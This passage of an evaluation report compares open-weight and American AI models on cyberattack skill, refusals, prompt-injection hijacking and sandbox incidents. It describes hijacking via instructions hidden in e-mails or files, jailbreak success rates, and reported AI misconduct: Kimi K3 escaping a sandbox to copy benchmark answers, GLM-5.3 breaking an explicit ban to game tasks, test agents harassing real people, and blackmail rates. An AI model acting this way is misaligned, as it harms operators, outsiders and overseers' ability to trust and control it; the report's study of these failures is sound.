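Cost matters for misuse because an attacker who can afford more attempts is more likely to succeed. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Someone running the weights on their own computers would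 pay a different price, but a small criminal group could afford ten or even a hundred attempts. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did no special work to elicit their best performance.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot AI had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026. On 23 July, a week after the model's announcement, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities, which gave governments initial findings while Moonshot could still have changed its plans. Working this quickly limited the assessment. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and K3's place on their chart of cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench.

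K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It often got part of the way from a flaw to an attack, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

The most worrying result, which the average doesn't show, is that K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to. The best closed models completed the range in six and seven runs out of ten. But ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

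The joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI had published a score of 21.4% six days earlier. Neither publication explains the change. Random error alone would produce a gap this large perhaps one time in twenty, so a difference in set-up is more likely. CAISI used its own version of the benchmark for the earlier score, with a limit of 300 messages per task. The joint assessment does not list its settings. The gap is too small to change the order of the models, but it shows that a difference of two or three points between publications means very little.

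### Six assessments of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It judged the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time. Over the next two and a half months, CAISI, Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute published results, and Epoch AI placed the model on its index of cyber skills.

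Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. It also said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The same article notes that the model scored lower than Western ones on other security and coding benchmarks.

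An analysis on the Italian site noze, *GLM-5.3*, gives reasons for caution. CyberGym is based on known flaws, so it does not measure the ability to find new ones. Counts of new flaws also shrink once people check them. CyberGym's own AI search for unknown flaws produced 759 crashes, which manual checking reduced to nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. If Z.ai's 2,436 findings were unchecked crashes, the same ratio would leave about 29. The findings were probably more reliable than unchecked crashes, since Z.ai had sorted them by severity.

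ExploitBench offers a better comparison because several assessors used it. The table gives their scores as percentages of the maximum. The GLM-5.3 figures come from 日本時事新聞.

| Assessor | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Attempts behind the GLM-5.3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | – | 54.4 | Not stated |
| CAISI | 21.4, then 24 (with UK AISI) | About 61 | Best of three per task |
| Japan's institute, first run | 17.5 | 3.8 | One per task |
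| Japan's institute, corrected run | 21.0 | 52.1 | One per task |

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 did far worse than its predecessor. 日本時事新聞 reports that the staff found from the logs that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so even good exploits would have gone unscored. The staff then changed three settings in the software around the model to pass its earlier reasoning back to it and turn on its reasoning mode. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 out of 16. Because the staff changed all three settings at once, they could not tell which had mattered most.

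A less careful assessor might have published the first result and reassured its government. The mistake was easy to spot because nobody expected a successor model to score so much lower than its predecessor. An error that cut the score by a fifth would have looked like an ordinary result.

In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the most severe level of exploit on eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This level covers arbitrary code execution and control over what the program does next. Attempting all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or less than $17 per task. Four weeks earlier, on 2 October, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2 for that report, although GLM-5.3 was already out.

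The comparison with the American model is less reliable because the institute reran both Chinese models with the corrected settings but kept its earlier figure of 32.6% for Opus 4.8. CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1%. GLM-5.3 would still be ahead of that, but by less.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Its score is higher than the Japanese one at least partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. A model with a one-in-three chance of reaching a milestone on each attempt has about a 70% chance of reaching it at least once in three. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since a single attempt shows how reliable the model is, while the best of three is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. CAISI's 61% does not show that GLM-5.3 has overtaken Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%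 in July, unless CAISI scored both models in the same way.

Anthropic's researchers reached the most alarming conclusion, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Vonk (2026) reports their figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them.

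Anthropic sells closed models and had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber skills, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. However, its ExploitBench result is consistent with the Japanese institute's. Fifty successes in 410 attempts is about 12%, or about five of the 41 tasks per pass, and the Japanese institute saw arbitrary code execution on seven. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test. The other test is weaker evidence because the rise from zero to 4%, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had crossed a threshold, amounts to only four successes.

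Results from different assessors can mislead when placed side by side. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the leading models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of 41 tasks, or 49%. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 achieved it on 12%, but even Mythos Preview reached only 14%. Much of the gap between 49% and 12% must therefore come from how the assessors ran the test or counted success, or from which models the joint test included among the leaders, rather than from weakness in GLM-5.3.

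Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find unpublished flaws. One researcher had it work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single case chosen by a competitor, but it shows more than ExploitBench can, because the model had no patch to work from and could not have learned about the flaws in training.

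Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover from its own failures. It completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It failed at the other ten, so it was far from reliable even in networks built for testing.

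In a separate exercise, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used original code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it. Tests on well-known open-source code may therefore overstate how well any model would do on a company's private software.

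Epoch AI's estimate is the least dramatic. GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber skills, but it only matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The assessors agree that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for cyberattack, and those who also tested GLM-5.2 found a large improvement. They disagree about how close it is to the frontier, mostly because they measured different things. Anthropic found that it matched a model released in April on ExploitBench, a lag of about four months. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results to a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released eight months before GLM-5.3. Epoch's index, which combines several tests, puts the lag between those two figures. GLM-5.3 seems to be closer to the frontier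 in building exploits than in carrying out whole attacks, so a browser maker has less time to prepare than the general cyber lag suggests.

### The case for giving defenders such models

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who have to fix them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.3 could help companies that want a cheaper way to scan their own code. Companies that host the model themselves also keep that code private. Z.ai launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's skills can help defenders.

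Closed models help defenders too, but their developers decide who gets the strongest ones. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A small software company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is unlikely to be included in such a group. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of summer 2026, it needed a Chinese open-weight model because restrictions on American models hindered its work.

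The argument against open release is mainly about timing. Attackers can download the weights on the same day as defenders, and a flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and everyone affected installs it. The Japanese institute cites reports that attackers have already run open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model's launch by publicly warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. It describes the launch as lending credibility to both sides of the debate.

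Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders a short head start. The lag of open-weight models behind closed American ones gives them a much longer one, but only if enough defenders can use the closed model. An American company that tightly restricts access to prevent misuse therefore also reduces the benefit of being ahead.

Tests can also help defenders decide what to repair first. The Japanese institute proposes that companies add a model's results to the information they already use, such as how severe a flaw is and whether criminals are known to exploit it. If a downloadable model has just built a working exploit for a flaw, a company would check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the patch. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better priorities. It warns companies against postponing a repair only because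 a model failed to exploit the flaw.

### Biology

The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone without expert training through work that now requires it. A knowledge test checks whether the model answers questions correctly. An uplift test is much closer to what a government needs to know, because it measures how much more a person achieves with the model than without it.

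Most of the evidence on open-weight models concerns knowledge. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. If that finding is right, there is no sign that Chinese developers are further behind in biology than in other fields.

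CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't check accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have scored as well as a correct one. The results are therefore some evidence about the model's safeguards, but they don't show how much it would help an attacker.

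A knowledge test can overstate or understate how much a model would help a beginner. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, equipment and materials, and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and a beginner may not be able to tell which of the model's suggestions to trust. But a model with an average exam score could still be very useful if it answers every question a beginner has.

To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless substitute that requires similar skills. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates. Such trials are slow and expensive, partly because they need many participants. Suppose that 5 out of 50 people succeed without the model and 10 out of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but if the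 model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% reliably, researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If its members already have an older open-weight model, a new one may add very little. Each release in a series could pass such a test while the total help available to a beginner kept growing, because nobody can withdraw the earlier weights. To detect this growth, researchers would need to keep one group that has no AI model.

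A trial that begins after a model's weights are released cannot inform the decision to release them. Governments could instead run trials on closed models, with the developers' cooperation, as soon as those models reach a worrying level of knowledge, and act on the results before open-weight models catch up.

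## Testing refusals, hijacking and unwanted actions

A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack even if it is capable of helping. Even one that refuses every criminal request can be unsafe to use, because it may follow instructions planted by strangers or ignore those of its user. CAISI grouped refusals and hijacking under "security" when it announced its DeepSeek results in 2025, but its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers them in separate chapters. Separating them makes more sense because the two failures harm different people. Refusing to write a phishing e-mail protects the people who would have received it, while resisting hijacking protects whoever runs the agent. Staying within the user's instructions protects the user, and sometimes outsiders as well, since an agent with internet access can do damage elsewhere.

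Refusals do little to stop a malicious person who has the weights, because further training can remove the refusals. They still matter to a company that builds a customer chatbot on a downloaded model, since its customers can enter any prompt but cannot change the weights. Hijacking and agents that break their instructions are as dangerous on a company's own computers as on the developer's, and a company that hosts the model itself has no developer watching for either.

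### How the tests work

To test refusals, an evaluator sends harmful requests and grades the answers. CAISI's private cyber set has 30 requests on subjects such as planning attacks, sabotage and getting past defences. Each one states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because the same technical question often has a legitimate use. An AI grader decides whether the model complied fully. CAISI also checks each answer for keywords specific to the question, since a model may agree to help and then give nothing useful. It then repeats the test with 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reports the one that works best on each model. With only 30 requests, one changed answer moves the result by more than three percentage points.

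A hijacking test involves two tasks, one from the user and one from the attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes this design using AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich. The user gives the agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, bank or travel service. The evaluator hides instructions for the attacker's task in data the agent has to read, such as an e-mail or a file. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

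The result depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. The strongest known attack hijacked an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. American and British testers then developed new attacks against that model, using one set of user tasks to find them and another to measure them, and the success rate rose to 81%. A good score against published attacks may therefore mean only that the developer has dealt with those attacks.

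The measured success rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. CAISI tried five attacker tasks once each and succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would practically always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each task would do. The tasks included sending an innocuous e-mail to a stranger and downloading and running a malicious script.

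### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents running on American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in tests of one attack, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, against 4% for the American models. An agent that fails more than a third of the time is unfit to handle e-mail from strangers, and even a 4% failure rate is a concern if an attacker can send hundreds of messages.

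The gap on refusals was wider still. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's announcement gives no sample sizes, but an 86-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if CAISI used only a few dozen requests.

Hartford, who makes models with their refusals removed, objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He argued that this would have shown that open models generally have fewer safety layers. He is wrong that the comparison had no open model, because it included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which he himself calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak". But the announcement gives a single rate for all the American models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the developer's country and how much to the model being open. Hartford attributes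 DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to suspect malice, but the company running the agent is equally exposed whatever the cause.

Results were more mixed by July 2026. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, using four attacker tasks and placing the hostile text in emails, calendar entries or documents. It chose the best attack for each combination in advance, on separate data. None of the attacks worked, even though CAISI counted a partly completed attacker task as a hijacking. GLM-5.2 also refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

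GLM-5.2's result is a large improvement on R1-0528's, but it is not part of a general trend among Chinese models. The two models come from different companies, and CAISI did not use the same tests on both. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in 2026, and GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than either against hijacking and jailbreaks. Z.ai has evidently shown that a developer can publish weights with much better defences than DeepSeek's had in 2025.

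GLM-5.2 did less well when CAISI used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. It withstood more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test is more realistic but also more limited, since it covered only one attacker task and one place for the hostile text, with five runs per model. An attacker could do the same on a downloaded copy for as long as they liked, and nobody would notice the failed attempts.

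The refusals also did not extend to practical work. GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit on ten ExploitBench tasks, probably because the tasks don't mention a crime. A model trained to detect a stated harmful purpose will find none in a request to turn a software flaw into a working exploit, which is also a normal job for a security researcher. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

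The same distinction helps explain an apparent conflict with SaferAI's results. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. A model can refuse an openly criminal question and still complete a task that would be just as useful to a criminal. Tests of later Chinese models had similar results. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, as Pogorelec reports.

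Refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. That would frustrate an attacker, but Hugging Face ran into the same kind of restriction while investigating a break-in. Refusal tests measure how often a model refuses, but a government still has to decide which refusals it wants.

### Evidence from a public contest

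A competition run by the security company Gray Swan provides the most useful check on CAISI's hijacking results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The attacker could write part of one outside source, such as an e-mail or a code file, and had to make the agent do something harmful without the agent's final reply revealing it. Software usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI grader scored the reply.

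Attacks succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude and Gemini are both closed American models, yet Gemini's rate was 17 times Claude's, a larger ratio than CAISI had found between DeepSeek and the American frontier. Part of Gemini's poor result came from tasks in which the agent operates a computer through screenshots, which Kimi K2 could not attempt because it doesn't process images. Without those tasks, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

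Open-weight models generally did worse than the Claude and GPT families. The open-weight models included SecAlign-70B from the American company Meta, so this pattern supports Hartford's suspicion that openness explains some of what CAISI presented as a national difference. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise says that more capable models were not always more robust, and recommends comparative tests to help users choose a model.

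The percentages are not forecasts of real attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker usually lacks this information. Participants also chose their own targets, so some models faced more skilled attackers than others. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, which covers their companies' models, but participants saw the models only under random names, which limits the scope for favouritism.

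The researchers then tried the successful attacks on each model against all the others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a stronger model look more robust than it is. None of the 31 public attacks tried on GLM-5.2 worked, but this would be better evidence of robustness if some of them had previously worked on the most robust closed models. Newer attacks of this kind exist, because Gray Swan has continued to run the contest, with rounds as recent as August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

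### Filtered services and bare weights

In the refusal and hijacking tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, because that is how someone hosting them would receive them. The tests therefore did not include any filters on the Chinese developers' own services.

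This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model. It does not show which developer trained its model better, because a filter may have stopped a request that the American model itself would have answered. At least for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI could have found out how much of the American advantage lay in the models themselves by running the 30 malicious requests on the unfiltered versions it had used to measure capability.

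The comparison also leaves out filters that a careful adopter could add. Hartford recommends running a second model to check both prompts and answers, and The Next Web reports that the French developer Mistral has released a small open-weight model for this purpose. Tests of the bare weights therefore understate the protection an honest company could have, but they may overstate the public's protection against a criminal, who will add no filter and may also remove the refusals.

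Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service and through an American hosting company that ran the official weights without a filter. The service refused 98% of unsafe requests and 70% of harmless ones, while the unfiltered weights refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and 4% of harmless ones. Testing only the service would have made the model seem far too cautious, because many of the service's refusals were empty answers, probably returned by Moonshot's filter. The filter may not explain every other difference, since the service ran with the model's reasoning on and the other host ran with it off. This is also one person's audit, though its logs are public.

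Agarwal's jailbreak results also don't divide neatly into safe American and unsafe Chinese models. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, where a lower score is better, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032, Kimi K3 0.048, OpenAI's older GPT-4o 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. Like tests with old hijacking attacks, a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones. American filters also fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the models' operators can still fix the weakness.

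### Broken instructions and sandbox incidents

A model can also do harm without an attacker. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a series of tasks and explicitly banned it from writing out code it remembered from training. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, which means breaking a task's rules to get a result that scores well. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have recorded a success. Copying remembered code is harmless in itself, but ignoring an explicit ban would be dangerous in an agent told not to touch a company's live database.

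A more public case involved Kimi K3 in August 2026. The American firm Frontier Security was testing the model in a sandbox developed by UK AISI. A sandbox is a closed environment, in this case meant to keep the model off the internet. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model got online, copied the benchmark's answers from GitHub and read the solution from the disk. It did not have to hack anything, because there was a gap in the configuration. According to *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while UK AISI blamed the tester's configuration. Both explanations can be true, because a sound sandbox would have prevented the incident, but a company hosting an agent can also leave a gap by mistake and would prefer a model that did not use it.

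Frontier Security warned that other models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. American models had already done something similar, so the behavior isn't specific to Chinese models. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Four cases are too few to rank the models, and a weaker model may be worse at finding the answers.

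The incidents involving American models that summer were more serious. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems broke into a real company, which Kimi K3 did not do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in July, agents in a British cyber test took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

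These actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. That share is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. UK AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the set-up only partly explains their behaviour.

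Agarwal's audit includes one of the few tests that put American and Chinese models through the same situation, a fictional scenario in which the model has an opportunity for blackmail. DeepSeek V4 Pro took it in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3 did so in 4% of runs through Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on the unfiltered weights. DeepSeek's figure is alarming, but it comes from a single scenario. Kimi K3's results are also hard to interpret because the model wrote that it was being tested in all 100 of its transcripts that Agarwal read. It might behave differently when it has no reason to think so.

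In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna called the Kimi K3 incident and the model's failure to refuse cyber tasks "security vulnerabilities", and asked how the Commerce Department would keep future Chinese models from causing similar incidents (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He did not mention the American cases. Better refusals would not have kept Kimi K3 offline, because nobody had asked it for anything harmful.

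The precautions are much the same whichever country a model comes from. After its own incident, UK AISI decided to restrict internet access in its cyber ranges and to monitor tests while they run. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers. A company that hosts the model has to do all of this itself.

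## What a test result means when anyone can modify the weights

CAISI tested one set of GLM-5.2 files under one set of conditions. Anyone who downloads those files can change the model, so the results describe it before any changes. Many users compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, or fine-tune it, which means they train it further for their own work. They can also remove its refusals or merge its weights with those of a related model. The resulting models are called derivatives. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

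A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code or open files. The Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench failed, which showed how much the settings of such software matter. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including an agent's permissions and its sandbox. Unlike a company testing its own system, a government testing a downloaded model cannot know what systems other people will build around it.

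Attackers already use such combinations. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security, cites public reports about break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. A test of the DeepSeek model alone would not have measured what the model and the tool could do together.

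People who want to misuse a model may also choose a version that does not refuse requests. In April 2026, researchers from a Homeland Security centre on terrorism told members of Congress that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026).

A government can measure an open-weight model's capabilities, and it can make its own modifications to the model and test the result. A refusal score for the original model is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with an altered one. Some people conclude that governments therefore needn't test the safety of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* sets out this argument and notes that removing the safeguards takes only minutes in some cases,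 but it still recommends that the government review these models.

### Which results are lower bounds

A capability score is normally a lower bound on what a skilled user can get from the model, because the user can add training, tools or computing time, and can go back to the original files if a change makes the model worse. The same reasoning applies to ease of misuse. If a simple prompt gets harmful help from the published model, an attacker can use that prompt and may find an easier method.

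CAISI says its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 "provide a lower bound" because they measure misuse "through prompting alone". It also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around even robust safeguards. Its appendix says it did not test "any model versions whose model-level safeguards had been removed". This also limits the capability results, since a model that refuses a task gets no credit even if it could do it. The effect on GLM-5.2's cyber scores was probably small, because the model never refused in CAISI's exploit-building test. DeepSeek V4 Pro did refuse some of UK AISI's short cyber tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

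A score inflated by contamination is not a lower bound on a model's capability. A Chinese model's measured lag behind American models is not a lower bound either, because better training or tools for that model would shorten the lag, while drawing out more of the American model's skills would lengthen it.

Modifying a model can improve or worsen its results on agent hijacking and political slant. A criminal can pick the most dangerous version of a model, but the risk to an honest company depends on the version it runs. That version might resist hijacking better than the original if the company has trained it to ignore instructions hidden in documents, but it might also be easier to hijack. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on harmless examples weakened the refusals of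 Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper did not test hijacking, but its result gives a company good reason to repeat all its safety tests after fine-tuning.

A model's political slant is just as changeable. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Someone else could add a slant to a model that had none. A government's finding about the original weights, good or bad, therefore doesn't cover a product built on them.

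### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company says the two share a base model and "every gain comes from post-training". Pre-training produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems.

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai mainly expanded its use of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a simulated workspace, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. Z.ai counted that agent's verdict only if the agent had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

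The table compares the scores that Z.ai published for the two models. The last column converts each change into odds.

| Test | Kind of task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |
| CyberGym | Confirming software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Work on a computer's command line | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
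| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Developing attacks | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks | 3.7 |

These are the developer's own figures, but the Japanese institute found nearly the same rise on ExploitBench. The testing company Artificial Analysis found a rise from 53 to 60 points on its general index. Further training improved the model's academic answers only a little but nearly quadrupled its odds of success on the two tests of attack-building.

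Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws, but it says the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected". Assessors therefore have to consider companies that want a better programming assistant, as well as people who set out to build a weapon, because such a company may also produce a better hacking tool and may publish it.

Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 with its own training software, plenty of computing power, staff who knew the model well, and training data it has not disclosed. A rival AI company or a well-funded state might manage something similar, but a criminal group would have found it very hard. Evaluators therefore cannot infer from GLM-5.3 what criminals could have made from GLM-5.2, although criminals could download the new model once Z.ai published its weights.

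### How long an assessment stays useful

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Eight days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which CAISI and UK AISI soon found to be better at building exploits. GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. CAISI had described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model "when it was released", and it was right to limit the claim to that time.

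Other findings stay valid for longer. A score for a particular set of weights under stated conditions remains valid because that set is fixed. Any laboratory with a copy can repeat the test years later, whereas the operator of a hosted service may alter or withdraw the model. A finding that a model can do something dangerous also remains true, although it matters less once better models are available.

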